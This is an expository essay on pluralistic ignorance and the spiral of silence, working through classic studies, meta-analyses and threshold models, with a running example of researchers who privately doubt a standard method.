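# Pluralistic ignorance and the spiral of silence in expert communities

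## What pluralistic ignorance is and what it is not

Pluralistic ignorance is a term from social psychology for a situation in which members of a group misjudge, in the same direction, what the others think or feel. In the best-known cases, people go along with a custom that most of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others are content with it. Researchers have used the idea to explain the slow decline of racial segregation in the United States, heavy drinking at universities and the weak public response to climate change. In principle, it also applies to scientific fields and professions, whose members may have the same doubt while each believes that few colleagues share it.

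Suppose a department has 100 researchers, 60 of whom privately think a standard method in their field is unreliable. An outsider asks every member, in confidence, whether they doubt the method and how many of the 100 they think doubt it. Most guess 25, which is also the average guess. A researcher's own opinion of the method is her first-order belief, and what she thinks her colleagues believe is a second-order belief. The perception gap is the average predicted share minus the share who report the view. In this department it is 25 minus 60, or −35 percentage points.

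A department could reach this state without anyone lying. Perhaps 12 of the 60 doubters ever mention their doubts, while 36 of the 40 others defend the method in seminars. A newcomer who hears all 48 opinions, 12 of them critical, concludes that a quarter of the department has doubts. The newcomer's count is correct, and the only mistake is treating the people who talk as a fair sample of the department.

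The term has a strict and a weak sense. In the strict sense, most members of a group hold a view, but most believe that most others do not. The department fits the strict sense, since 60 is more than half and most members guess a number well below half. In the weak sense, members need only misjudge in the same direction how common a view is, whether or not a majority holds it. *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a Reed College teaching page, uses the weak sense and contrasts a group's actual norm (the average of what its members think) with the norm they perceive.

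An average guess below half does not prove pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. If 60 researchers guess 60 and the other 40 guess 20, the average is 44, although most of the department has the number exactly right. Sznajd-Weron and Kamińska (2025), in *Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, cite a study in which 66 to 80 per cent of Americans supported major climate policies, but the average estimate of that support was only 37 to 43 per cent. With averages so low, the strict sense very probably applies, but confirming it would require the spread of individual guesses.

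Authors also differ on whether the term describes a person or a group. Sznajd-Weron and Kamińska adopt a definition by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and her co-author Yoshitaka Fukui, under which pluralistic ignorance is the belief that one's private thoughts differ from those of others, even though one's public behaviour is identical. That would cover a single researcher who misreads her colleagues, but it would exclude the department above, where some doubters speak and others do not. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, argues that only groups can be in this state, because the errors have to be shared and systematic. Miller's version suits the study of professions better, since one person who guesses 25 when everyone else guesses 60 has only made an individual mistake.

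### Origins: fraternities, card-playing and campus drinking

Floyd Allport, an American social psychologist, described an "illusion of universality" of opinion in 1924. According to Miller, Allport started from the fact that social life depends on knowing one's peers' feelings and habits, which people have to infer from limited and possibly misleading evidence. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book.

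Katz and Allport surveyed students at Syracuse University. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, they asked several hundred for their own opinions on contested campus questions and for the typical student's opinion. One question was whether fraternities should admit minority students. Most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. Miller's explanation is that those in favour were a majority who believed they were a minority. The answers show this error, but that it caused the votes is an inference, though a natural one.

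Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, found a similar pattern outside the university in his 1932 study of a small community in upstate New York, which he called Elm Hollow. Many residents privately disapproved of the strict bans on card-playing and dancing that the local church endorsed, but observed them in public, and each assumed that most neighbours believed in them. Schanck attributed the misperception partly to one vocal and devout resident. A single outspoken person can mislead a community before anyone's silence adds to the effect.

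Psychologists then did little work on the subject. Miller counts 13 entries for the term in the main psychology database from the five decades after it was coined. Much of the modern evidence comes from a revival of interest in student drinking.

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (author of the 2023 review) published four studies of drinking at Princeton University. They asked students from all four years how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) recount in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that the students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. A representative sample cannot be less comfortable, on average, than the population it represents, so the students as a group must have misjudged the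 average if they reported their own feelings candidly. They also overestimated how uniform their peers' support for drinking was.

An earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, shows how large such errors can be. Students chose which of five statements about drinking was closest to their own feelings, and then which was closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose for themselves a moderate statement that accepted occasional drunkenness as long as it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one of them to describe the campus.

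Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. The men's private attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly ascribed to the average student, while the women's did not. In a separate study, both men and women who believed they were out of step showed signs of alienation from the university and their peers. The finding about men matters because if enough people adopt the view they wrongly attributed to everyone else, the error comes true and a later survey finds nothing unusual. Miller remarks that if this always happened, researchers would catch only a fraction of the cases. One semester at one university is weak evidence for any general claim about differences between men and women.

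### Three things to show separately

A profession suffers from pluralistic ignorance when many of its members privately hold a view, the members share a mistaken belief about how many do, and that mistake causes them to keep quiet or conform. Evidence for one of these conditions is rarely evidence for the others.

Surveys can mismeasure private views. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 researchers doubt the method, and that doubters are more likely to answer a survey about it. If 30 of the 40 doubters and 20 of the 60 others reply, then 30 of the 50 replies express doubt, and the survey result is 60 per cent. This is nonresponse bias, in which people who answer differ from those who do not. If members of the department guess that 25 of the 100 doubt the method, they are still wrong in the weak sense, but the hidden majority is an artefact of the survey.

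It is harder to establish that pluralistic ignorance causes silence. People may keep quiet because they have signed a confidentiality agreement or because a senior colleague punishes dissent, even when they judge their colleagues' views accurately. Silence also causes misperception. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) describe a cycle in which people who avoid an important topic come to misjudge what their peers think, and then talk about it even less. Finding both silence and misperception in one survey therefore does not establish which came first. Miller concedes that the typical study of pluralistic ignorance gives it a causal role without always supporting that claim.

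The most direct test is to correct the error and see whether behaviour changes. Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned 452 first-year Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion in the first weeks of term. One group saw and discussed data on how their peers misjudged one another's comfort with drinking, while the other discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second.

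This is good evidence that a shared misperception can drive behavior, but it has limits. The students reported their own drinking, only some of the participants took part in the follow-up, and the university did not allow a comparison group with no discussion at all. Schroeder and Prentice had thought that students might come to believe in a lower standard of acceptable drinking. Their further results suggested instead that the existing standard had less influence on them. Learning that support for a norm is patchy may be enough to weaken it, even if people do not change their idea of what the norm is.

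### Hard cases

Suppose 36 per cent of a department hold a view and the average guess is 10 per cent. The perception gap is −26 points, but this is pluralistic ignorance only in the weak sense, because the holders are a minority. The error could still matter a great deal. If someone who holds the view sits down with four randomly chosen colleagues, the chance that at least one agrees with her is about 83 per cent. If she believes the 10 per cent figure, she will put that chance at about 34 per cent and may well not raise the subject. The weak sense is therefore worth keeping, but it does not support claims about what "most" of the group secretly thinks.

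Suppose a department is evenly split over the method, and everyone correctly guesses that about 50 percent support it. Members may still avoid the topic at lunch because they have argued about it too often. They are keeping their views private, but this isn't pluralistic ignorance, because they aren't wrong about what their colleagues think and would learn nothing from a published survey.

Neither sense of the term applies to an open secret, in which all 100 researchers doubt the method, each correctly believes that all the others doubt it, and nobody mentions it. The perception gap is zero. The researchers may lack common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. By contrast, the courtiers in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, whom Sznajd-Weron and Kamińska use as an illustration, each see no cloth and believe that the others do.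 If each courtier had known that the rest saw nothing, the story would have been about an open secret, and the outward behaviour would have looked the same. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to ask people about their second-order beliefs.

The definition is hardest to apply to colleagues who have no settled view. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that students in the classic cases are normally in this position. Nobody ordinarily asks a heavy-drinking student whether everyone ought to drink heavily, and there may be no fact about what she would prefer. On this account, she is ignorant of a whole dimension of her own attitudes as well as of the statistics. If so, a questionnaire partly creates the private opinions it seems to uncover.

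The objection is weaker for people who form opinions for a living, but it still applies. Of the 60 doubters in the department, perhaps 25 have never thought about the method and ticked "unreliable" because they had to give an answer. In that case only 35 seriously hold the view, compared with an average guess of 25, and there is no hidden majority. A survey that offered "no opinion" as an answer and repeated the question some weeks later would help separate the two groups.

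### Ideas that resemble it

The **false consensus effect** is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. A group can show both this effect and pluralistic ignorance, although Simply Psychology calls one the mirror image of the other, which suggests that a group can have only one. In Miller's more exact account, researchers detect false consensus as a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others, and pluralistic ignorance as a difference between the average estimate and the truth. Suppose that the 60 doubters guess that there are 35 doubters, and the other 40 researchers guess 10. The doubters' guesses are higher than the others', which is false consensus, and the average guess is 25, far below 60, which is pluralistic ignorance.

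**Groupthink** is the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the process by which small, cohesive groups of competent people reach bad decisions. One symptom is an illusion of unanimity, in which members wrongly believe that everybody else agrees with the decision. Within a committee, this illusion is hard to distinguish from pluralistic ignorance and may be an instance of it. But if researchers who have never met make the same misjudgement about their field, groupthink cannot be the explanation, because they are not a cohesive group making a decision.

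**Preference falsification** means publicly stating a view other than one's private one because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea to explain events such as the collapse of Communist rule in Eastern Europe. In his model, as Ross and Wang set it out, people weigh the satisfaction of saying what they think against the effect on their reputation. The term describes what a person does, whereas pluralistic ignorance concerns what people believe about one another. Detecting preference falsification therefore means comparing what the same person says in public and in confidence. A doubter who praises the method in a seminar has falsified a preference, but the 48 doubters who say nothing have not.

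Ross and Wang propose the speed of change as a further sign. A norm can collapse suddenly where people have been falsifying their preferences, but it tends to erode slowly, as student drinking has, where they have only been misinformed about their peers. The sign is suggestive but imperfect. Katz and Schanck wrote in 1938 that support for Prohibition in the United States collapsed "like a punctured balloon" once polls measured it, and Miller treats this as a case of pluralistic ignorance. Ross and Wang do allow for faster change when a highly credible source corrects everyone at once. The speed of a collapse is also known only afterwards, so it is of little help in diagnosing a profession that is still quiet.

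**Self-censorship** is withholding a view because one expects social or professional penalties for expressing it. Pluralistic ignorance often keeps people quiet through self-censorship, but people can also self-censor without misjudging what others think. The test is whether a silent person speaks once she is told the true distribution of opinion. Miller gives the example of White parents in the 1950s who learned that most other White parents would also let their children play with Black children. They might not have acted differently if they still expected a rebuke from even a few neighbours. Similarly, a junior researcher may stay silent because one person on her promotion committee is hostile, even if she knows that most of her colleagues agree with her.

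An **informational cascade** begins when people decide in sequence and see what others chose but not why. For example, one researcher adopts a method after trying it herself. A second sees her choice and adopts the method too, despite a mildly discouraging trial. After several such adoptions, a latecomer can reasonably set aside quite strong contrary results. A confidential ballot distinguishes a cascade from pluralistic ignorance. In a cascade, people will say in confidence that the method is probably sound, because others' behaviour has persuaded them, whereas in pluralistic ignorance they will say that they doubt it.

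The spiral of silence is the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who think their view is unpopular speak up less, which makes that view look even rarer. It describes one way pluralistic ignorance can arise or grow.

### What is particular to expert groups

Some of the evidence comes from professions, though not scientific ones. Miller describes a 1972 study in which few schoolteachers supported a strict, distrustful approach to controlling pupils, but most believed that most of their colleagues did. Research on prisons found that guards underestimated how far other guards shared their relatively sympathetic attitudes to inmates. The hardliners were the most likely to appoint themselves spokesmen. The closest case to an expert panel is a 2005 study of company directors by Westphal and Bednar, summarised by Simply Psychology. Directors of struggling firms doubted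 the strategy but assumed that their fellow directors were confident in it, and they let it run longer than they individually thought wise.

Researchers work in small networks. People who meet often have more chances to discover what others think, but one forceful colleague also accounts for more of what each person hears. Small samples alone do not produce the shared error. If 60 per cent of a field holds a view and each member knows the true opinions of five colleagues, about 32 per cent of members will find that most of their five disagree with it. The other 68 per cent will find a majority in favour, and the mistakes roughly cancel out. For everyone to err in the same direction, something must distort what colleagues reveal.

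Peer review is a plausible source of such distortion. Authors usually do not know who their referees are, and they have an incentive to leave out whatever they expect a referee to dislike. The published literature then reflects what authors thought would pass review, and readers may take it as what the field believes.

Concern for reputation gives researchers a stronger incentive to keep doubts to themselves. Miller and Cathy McFarland found in 1987 that confused students did not ask for help because they feared embarrassment, but assumed that others kept quiet because they understood. A student who asks a foolish question loses little, but a researcher's career depends on her reputation for good judgement, which may suffer if she voices a doubt that turns out to be hers alone.

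Experts also defer to people they presume to be specialists. A statistician who doubts a method but hears no complaint from the people who use it every day may conclude that they have examined the problem and dismissed it, when in fact they are waiting for a statistician to raise it. Such deference is often sensible, but it makes pluralistic ignorance harder to distinguish from an informational cascade, because the statistician may end up abandoning the doubt. Competence does not prevent pluralistic ignorance. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, argue that it can arise in groups of perfectly rational agents.

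These are reasons to look for pluralistic ignorance among experts, but they fall well short of showing that it is common there. According to Miller's review, people in the aggregate are very good at estimating how widespread beliefs and practices are, and the striking errors stand out against this general accuracy. Until someone has asked the members of a particular field both questions, it is reasonable to assume that they have roughly the right idea of one another.

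## The spiral of silence and how well it has held up

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who ran a polling institute in West Germany, developed the theory of the spiral of silence to explain a puzzle in her polling before the 1965 federal election. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, a university summary of the theory, the two main parties were level in voting intentions while expectations about who would win swung sharply. She came to think that voters were responding to the climate of opinion, meaning which side seemed to be gaining ground. She published the theory in two articles in 1974 and then in a book. In the book's second edition, *The Spiral of Silence* (1993), she answered criticism that had built up since 1980.

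### The theory step by step

The theory assumes that people want to avoid isolation, which makes them wary of voicing views that others reject. Donsbach, a colleague of Noelle-Neumann's at the University of Mainz, defends the theory in *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory* and traces this premise to the conformity experiments of Solomon Asch and Stanley Milgram. Asch's volunteers judged the lengths of lines in a group, and many went along with the majority even when it was obviously wrong.

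Because people fear isolation, they monitor what others think. Noelle-Neumann believed they have a "quasi-statistical sense" that lets them judge fairly accurately how opinion is distributed, even among strangers. They learn from the people around them which views would isolate a speaker, and from the mass media what the majority seems to think.

People decide whether to speak or keep quiet based on which view they think most people hold now and which they expect most people to hold in future. They can therefore stop voicing a view that is still common but losing ground.

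Finally, these choices change what everyone else sees. For example, a town may be evenly divided over a hunting ban that the local newspaper supports. Some opponents conclude that the town is turning against them and take down their posters. Residents now see more posters for the ban than against it, and more opponents take theirs down. After a few rounds the town looks united, although nobody may have changed their mind.

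Noelle-Neumann limited the theory to disputes that meet three conditions. Opinion has to be changing, since people in a settled society already know which views are acceptable. The question has to have a moral side, so that people who hold the wrong view are seen as bad and not just mistaken. The mass media also have to take a recognisable position. Donsbach says she regarded tests that ignore the media's position as essentially meaningless, but he admits that she often published results without analysing media content herself. She took a quiet majority and a talkative minority as evidence of which side the media favoured. That reasoning is close to circular, because the theory also uses media coverage to explain why the majority is quiet.

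### The train test and the hard core

Noelle-Neumann devised the train test to measure willingness to speak in an ordinary survey interview. Interviewers asked people to imagine sharing a train compartment for several hours with a stranger who starts talking about, for example, a political party. In a split ballot, a random half of the sample heard that the stranger supported the party, and the other half heard that the stranger opposed it. Interviewers then asked whether they would like to talk to this person or would not think it worth their while. The survey also asked people what they thought themselves, what they believed most others thought and which view they expected to gain support. The theory predicts that people on the side that seems to be winning will be more willing to talk, whether or not the stranger agrees with them.

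Noelle-Neumann used the term "hard core" for people who go on speaking however unpopular their view becomes. They remain at the end of a spiral because they have grown used to isolation or no longer mind it. Their persistence explains why a losing view rarely vanishes. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any outspoken minority to the hard core. The idea did poorly in at least one large test. Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, identified hard-core respondents in surveys from 15 European countries and found that they were not consistently more outspoken than other people.

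### Objections to the premises

Much of the research assumes that people fear isolation but does not measure that fear. A person who declines to talk to a stranger on a train may be tired, polite or uninterested in politics rather than afraid. Critics whom Donsbach discusses add that people conform for other reasons, such as liking a group or weighing advantages against disadvantages. They also argue that some people respond to isolation with aggression and that conformity varies with personality. Donsbach replies that the theory never claimed fear was the only cause. That is reasonable, but it leaves unclear how much of the silence the theory explains. Some later studies ask people directly how much they fear isolation, which at least makes the premise testable.

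The quasi-statistical sense has a different problem. The false consensus effect leads some people to overestimate support for a view and others to underestimate it, so the average estimate can look accurate even when few individual estimates are. Critics suspect that Noelle-Neumann's aggregate figures hid errors of this kind. Some of her defenders argue that people sense the climate of opinion unconsciously, so asking them to estimate it is the wrong test. If they are right, nobody could find out whether a silent person had misjudged her colleagues' views, which we would need to know to identify pluralistic ignorance.

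The most important objection for professions is that people care more about what their friends and colleagues think than about national opinion. *Perceptions of Opinion "Climates" and Willingness to Discuss the Issue of Abortion*, a 1986 survey of 432 residents of Madison, Wisconsin, found that people who agreed with the national majority were more willing to discuss abortion with a stranger, but the pattern did not appear for another way of expressing an opinion. Pew Research Center asked Americans about Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance. Those who thought their friends and followers on social media disagreed with them were less likely to say they would state their views, both online and among friends, neighbours or co-workers. A study summarised by The Journalist's Resource found that people who trusted their neighbours more were more likely to assume that others shared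 their opinions, and more willing to express them.

Donsbach answered that friends and local opinion leaders also read newspapers and watch television, so they may be passing on the national climate of opinion. He knew of no study that had measured the media, the anonymous public and personal circles together, so his answer was a conjecture.

Also, people who say they would speak may not do so. In the train test, interviewees state what they would do in an imaginary scene, where nothing is at stake. They can easily overrate their courage or fail to foresee how awkward a real conversation would be. A spiral also requires people to actually stay silent, because others form their impression of public opinion from what people say and do.

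### What the pooled studies found

Meta-analyses of such surveys have found a weak correlation between believing that others share one's view and being willing to express it. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found a correlation of about 0.05. A follow-up in 2007 also found a small effect. The largest of these meta-analyses, by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski in 2018, covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10.

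A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0.10 means that perceived support accounts for about one per cent of the variation in willingness to speak. If 100 people feel supported, 100 feel outnumbered, and half of all 200 are willing to speak, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to 55 willing speakers in the first group and 45 in the second. At 0.05, the figures would be between 52 and 53 in the first group and between 47 and 48 in the second.

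An effect of this size would not hide a clear majority. In the imaginary department, 60 of the 100 researchers are doubters. If everyone thinks the doubters are outnumbered, and 45 per cent of the doubters and 55 per cent of the others speak, a listener hears 27 doubters and 22 defenders. Doubters then make up 55 per cent of the voices instead of 60 per cent. Making the two camps sound equal in number would take a correlation of 0.2, and the original example, with only 12 outspoken doubters against 36 defenders, would take one of almost 0.7.

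The strength of the link varied around this average. Thurre and colleagues report that in the 2018 analysis it made no difference whether people were judging the opinions of the whole country or of their own circle. The audience mattered more, and the link was strongest when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about an issue that touched their own lives. This goes against the picture of a citizen intimidated by strangers on a train, and suggests that the effect may be larger among people who have to keep dealing with one another.

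The true effect could be larger or smaller than the average suggests. It could be larger because crude questions obscure real relationships, and because many of the surveys covered disputes that did not meet Noelle-Neumann's own conditions. In a 2012 review described by Thurre and colleagues, Bodor judged that 28 of 32 studies had ignored or misjudged the timing of the dispute. The effect could be smaller because a correlation in a single survey does not show what causes what. Talkative people may discover more allies simply because they talk, and so feel better supported without any spiral.

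### Following opinion over time

A single survey can show a difference between two groups on one day, but not a spiral. Matthes (2015), in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, interviewed the same people three times about unemployment. He used a statistical model of each person's path over time to see whether changes in the opinion climate people perceived went with changes in how far they expressed an opinion. The results agreed with the theory. This is better evidence than a single survey, although it covers only one issue, and something else could have changed both perception and expression.

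Thurre and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using data on 195,194 people in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2016. They measured reported actions rather than intentions, counting someone as outspoken if, in the past year, they had signed a petition, displayed a campaign badge or sticker, or joined a demonstration. People who favoured immigration were more outspoken than its opponents in all 15 countries, which at a single point in time would look like silence among the opponents. Over time, however, supporters became less outspoken relative to opponents in France, Ireland and Switzerland, and more so in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. Results for attitudes to the European Union were similarly mixed, with no significant trend in most countries.

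The evidence that these trends are spirals running in different directions is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper did not predict which side would fall silent, so a significant trend either way counted in the theory's favour. The surveys did not ask how people perceived the climate of opinion, or what the petitions and demonstrations were about. In Ireland, the trend came from strong opponents of immigration becoming more outspoken, while supporters did not become quieter. In Hungary, supporters of immigration were a minority and still became more outspoken. The trends in Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom would disappear without the last of the eight survey rounds.

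### How the spiral relates to pluralistic ignorance

A spiral of silence can produce pluralistic ignorance, but pluralistic ignorance also arises without one. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study by Korte at Vassar, then a strongly liberal college. Students overestimated how liberal their peers were on many issues, and Korte attributed this to a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and teachers. People whose beliefs best fit a group's idea of itself tend to be the most willing to speak. Moderate students may simply have had less to say, and listeners would still have overestimated how liberal their peers were.

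A spiral of silence can also begin without anyone misjudging what others think. Suppose 20 members of a department of 100 reject a popular theory, and everyone knows this. Half of the 20 get tired of being outvoted and stop raising the matter. Critics are now 10 of the 90 people who still speak, or 11 per cent, and some of those ten may give up as well. Long-standing members still know that the true figure is 20 per cent. A new colleague who relies on what she hears will guess 11 per cent, and once enough newcomers have arrived, the department has pluralistic ignorance in the weak sense.

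The difference matters for any attempt to end the silence, because a published survey encourages people to speak only if they have underestimated their side. In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) studied people concerned about climate change. Those who knew that others shared their concern were more willing to discuss it, and in a second study, correcting mistaken impressions of others' opinions raised that willingness. Showing the same kind of figures to the 20 critics would confirm that they are outnumbered four to one, and might even quieten those who had hoped for more support.

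Noelle-Neumann assumed that people can reliably sense the distribution of opinion, which is hard to reconcile with pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge it together. The two are compatible if people accurately perceive what others say in public, but those public statements are a skewed sample of private opinion. Newer theoretical work treats the misperception as something that grows and fades. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) models how misperceptions develop in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and in "loose" ones, whose norms are flexible. The paper uses this difference to explain why some societies change faster than others, but a model of whole societies provides little evidence about how large the effect is in any particular group.

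### Applying the theory to experts

Nearly all this evidence concerns citizens talking about politics, whose main risk is an unpleasant conversation. Researchers have more to fear, because a few people decide whether they are hired, promoted, funded and published. The opinions of those people therefore matter more than opinion in the field as a whole. If 20 per cent of a field is strongly hostile to an idea, an author whose paper goes to three randomly chosen referees has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one hostile referee. She may leave the idea out while correctly believing that four fifths of her colleagues would not object. Researchers who survey such silence need to ask about the gatekeepers as well as the average colleague.

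Research on ordinary workplaces supports this shift of attention. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* cites work from 1992 in which employees' willingness to raise concerns depended on how approachable and responsive they found their supervisors. One person's likely reaction may therefore matter more than the general opinion in the office. However, hesitating to complain to a boss differs from disagreeing with other scientists over evidence, and surveys in which professors report holding back do not by themselves show whom they fear.

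The reference group also changes, from the public to the researcher's own field. In a version of the theory adapted to professions, a researcher whose view is popular with the public but rare in her field would speak freely in a newspaper interview and choose her words carefully at a conference. Journals, textbooks and keynote lectures would take the place of the mass media. Donsbach describes an "articulation function", by which the media supply words and arguments for the views they favour and leave people with other views short of them. In academia, likewise, a doubt would be much easier to raise in a seminar if it had a recognised name and a standard paper to cite.

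The theory's moral condition is harder to apply to experts. Noelle-Neumann limited the theory to morally charged issues, and whether a method is reliable is a question of fact. The theory could still apply where colleagues treat a position as a sign of bad character or of not being a serious scientist. Otherwise, a silent expert may fear being wrong more than being isolated, and deference to colleagues who seem to know more is the better explanation.

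Some features of academic life work against a spiral. Science rewards early dissenters who turn out to be right, and anonymous refereeing lets researchers make criticisms they would not make in public. Researchers also differ in how many others must speak before they will, which is the starting point of threshold models. The hard core of a profession would probably consist of people with permanent posts, those close to retirement and those who have already left. Their freedom to speak keeps a view alive, but if only they voice it, younger colleagues may conclude that it belongs to an older generation or to outsiders, and have one more reason to keep it to themselves.

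## Why silence can last among reasonable people and what ends it

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) bases a theory of group action on differences in people's thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits to her of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter, a sociologist, was thinking of choices such as joining a riot, but the approach suits a profession equally well. Kuran later took a similar approach to preference falsification.

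### How a majority gets stuck

Take the department of 100 researchers again, and suppose that 60 of them are privately concerned about the standard method. Their thresholds differ.

| Concerned researchers | Others who must speak first | Total speaking once they join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 25 | 35 | 60 |

In a department of 100, five people speak whatever others do. The next ten would speak only if ten others already had, so they keep quiet. Everyone else needs even more people to speak first, so the total stays at five and a visitor would think that 5 per cent of the department is concerned.

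Now suppose that five of the ten speak up together at a meeting. That makes ten people speaking, which is enough for the rest of the ten, so the total reaches 15. The 20 researchers who were waiting for 15 then join, and the resulting 35 are enough to bring in the last 25. The five who spoke up together each had only nine others speaking with them, one fewer than they wanted, until the rest joined. If only four had spoken up, the total would have stopped at nine, and those four would probably have gone quiet again.

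The 60 people hold the same opinions whether five of them speak or all of them do. Granovetter concluded that nobody can predict what a group will do by counting preferences. He compared two crowds of 100. In the first, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, and each person who acts triggers the next until everyone has joined. The second is identical except that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2, and only one person acts. A similarly small change could keep most of the department silent. If the 20 researchers needed 16 others to speak first instead of 15, the average threshold among the 60 would rise only from 21.3 to 21.6, but with the same five volunteers the number of speakers would stop at 15.

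All 100 researchers in this example could know that 60 are concerned, and still only five would speak, because the thresholds depend on how many people speak, not on how many agree. Pluralistic ignorance raises the thresholds further, since a researcher who thinks only ten are concerned expects a rougher reception than one who thinks 60 are.

Gavrilets and colleagues combine these influences in one formula. A person can voice a new view (x = 1), voice support for the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0), and she chooses whichever gives the highest value of

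u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂mx

Here b is any practical benefit of backing the new view, c is the downside of taking a public stand, y is a researcher's own attitude on a scale from −1 to 1, and m is what she believes the average attitude to be. The weights k₁ and k₂ measure how much she cares about being true to herself and about fitting in. If b is 0, both weights are 1 and c is 0.4, a mildly concerned researcher whose y is 0.3 speaks up for the new view when she puts the average attitude above 0.1. She defends the old view against her own opinion when she puts it below −0.7, and she says nothing in between. If anonymity or job security reduced c to 0.1, she would speak up at any estimate above −0.2. Reducing c can therefore end a silence that accurate information about others' attitudes would not, and accurate information can end a silence that reducing c would not.

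Many gatherings also begin in silence, which makes the first speaker important. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, simulate groups of 20 in which everyone starts out doing nothing, like students after a difficult lecture. Each member in turn either follows her own inclination or imitates the others. An imitator who has seen one person act follows with probability (1/20)^(1−γ), where γ measures how much influence a small minority has. This probability is about 22 per cent when γ is 0.5 and about 74 per cent when γ is 0.9. If people imitate too readily, nobody breaks the silence, and members eventually lose the inclination to act. Because each new meeting starts in silence, even for people who spoke at the last one, a department may need several seminars with an early critic before criticism seems normal.

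A single dissenter often achieves little. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) assigned a private objection to 16 of 20 language-model agents, then inserted one open objection into their discussion. For seven of the eight models, this raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26 per cent of scenarios; for the eighth, it did so in 48 per cent. The prompts supplied the private beliefs, so the experiment models how a group can stall but is not evidence about experts.

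### What an observer can infer from silence

Suppose 10 per cent of the 60 concerned researchers say what they think, compared with 50 per cent of the other 40. A listener who treats the speakers as a fair sample hears from six concerned researchers and 20 unconcerned ones, and concludes that 23 per cent of her colleagues share the concern.

A listener who knows both speaking rates avoids this mistake. She divides 6 by 0.10 and 20 by 0.50, and gets 60 concerned researchers and 40 unconcerned. She can also treat silence as a sign of concern, because 54 of the 74 silent researchers, or 73 per cent, are concerned. Reticence among the concerned therefore misleads a careful observer only if she also misjudges how likely each group is to speak. A listener who knows that concerned colleagues are quieter, but not by how much, can still underestimate their share. If she thinks they are half as likely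 to speak as the others, when they are really a fifth as likely, she will estimate it at about 38 per cent.

She cannot learn the rates by listening. Six concerned voices, 20 unconcerned ones and 74 silent colleagues could mean that only those six are concerned. They could just as well mean that 80 are concerned and the other 20 have all spoken. Without outside information, assuming equal rates is a natural starting point. The error lasts because the people who could correct it stay silent.

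Researchers also soften the opinions they do express. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, treat an expressed opinion as a weighted average of the speaker's private opinion and what the people around her have been saying. Suppose a researcher's private concern is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, her circle expresses 0.2 on average, and she gives her own view a weight of 0.3. She will express a concern of 0.38, and anyone who takes her at her word will think she is mildly concerned. In this model, a lasting gap forms between what people think and what they say for almost all parameter values. If one person becomes more resistant to pressure, the opinions everyone else expresses also shift.

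A group can misjudge its members' views even when everyone is open. Gavrilets and colleagues show that pluralistic ignorance can arise simply because private attitudes change faster than people's beliefs about one another. If a failed replication changed most minds in a department last spring, each researcher would know that her own view had changed, but she might still judge her colleagues by papers they wrote three years ago. This error tends to correct itself as newer papers appear, unlike one that rests on silence.

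### Can the mistake be rational?

A researcher who hides her concern knows from her own case that people can look calm when they are worried. Philosophers disagree about whether she can still reasonably believe that her colleagues are as calm as they look.

Bjerring and colleagues argue that reasonable people can fall into pluralistic ignorance. They consider an idealised group in which all members privately believe something, believe that everyone else believes the opposite, act against their own belief, and take the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what they think. Acting against one's own belief is sensible if standing apart would be worse than going along. Inferring other people's beliefs from their behaviour is also sensible, because behaviour is usually a good guide to belief. A student at a party can see dozens of people who appear to enjoy drinking, and this may outweigh the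 only evidence she has that they might not, which is that she is pretending herself. Bjerring and colleagues allow that the emperor's courtiers are different. Each courtier can see that the emperor is naked and has good reason to think that the others can see it too, so he ought to suspect that they are pretending.

In *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Grosz replies that this weighs the two pieces of evidence wrongly. Suppose a shopper sees a table that looks red, and a clerk then tells her that a red light is shining on it. The shopper no longer has a good reason to think the table is red, though the clerk has not said it is another colour. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater. Grosz applies the idea to a dictator's 30 advisers, who all praise a policy because he punishes dissent cruelly. An adviser who privately thinks the policy unsound can work out that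 the others would praise it whatever they thought, so their praise should not persuade her that they believe in it.

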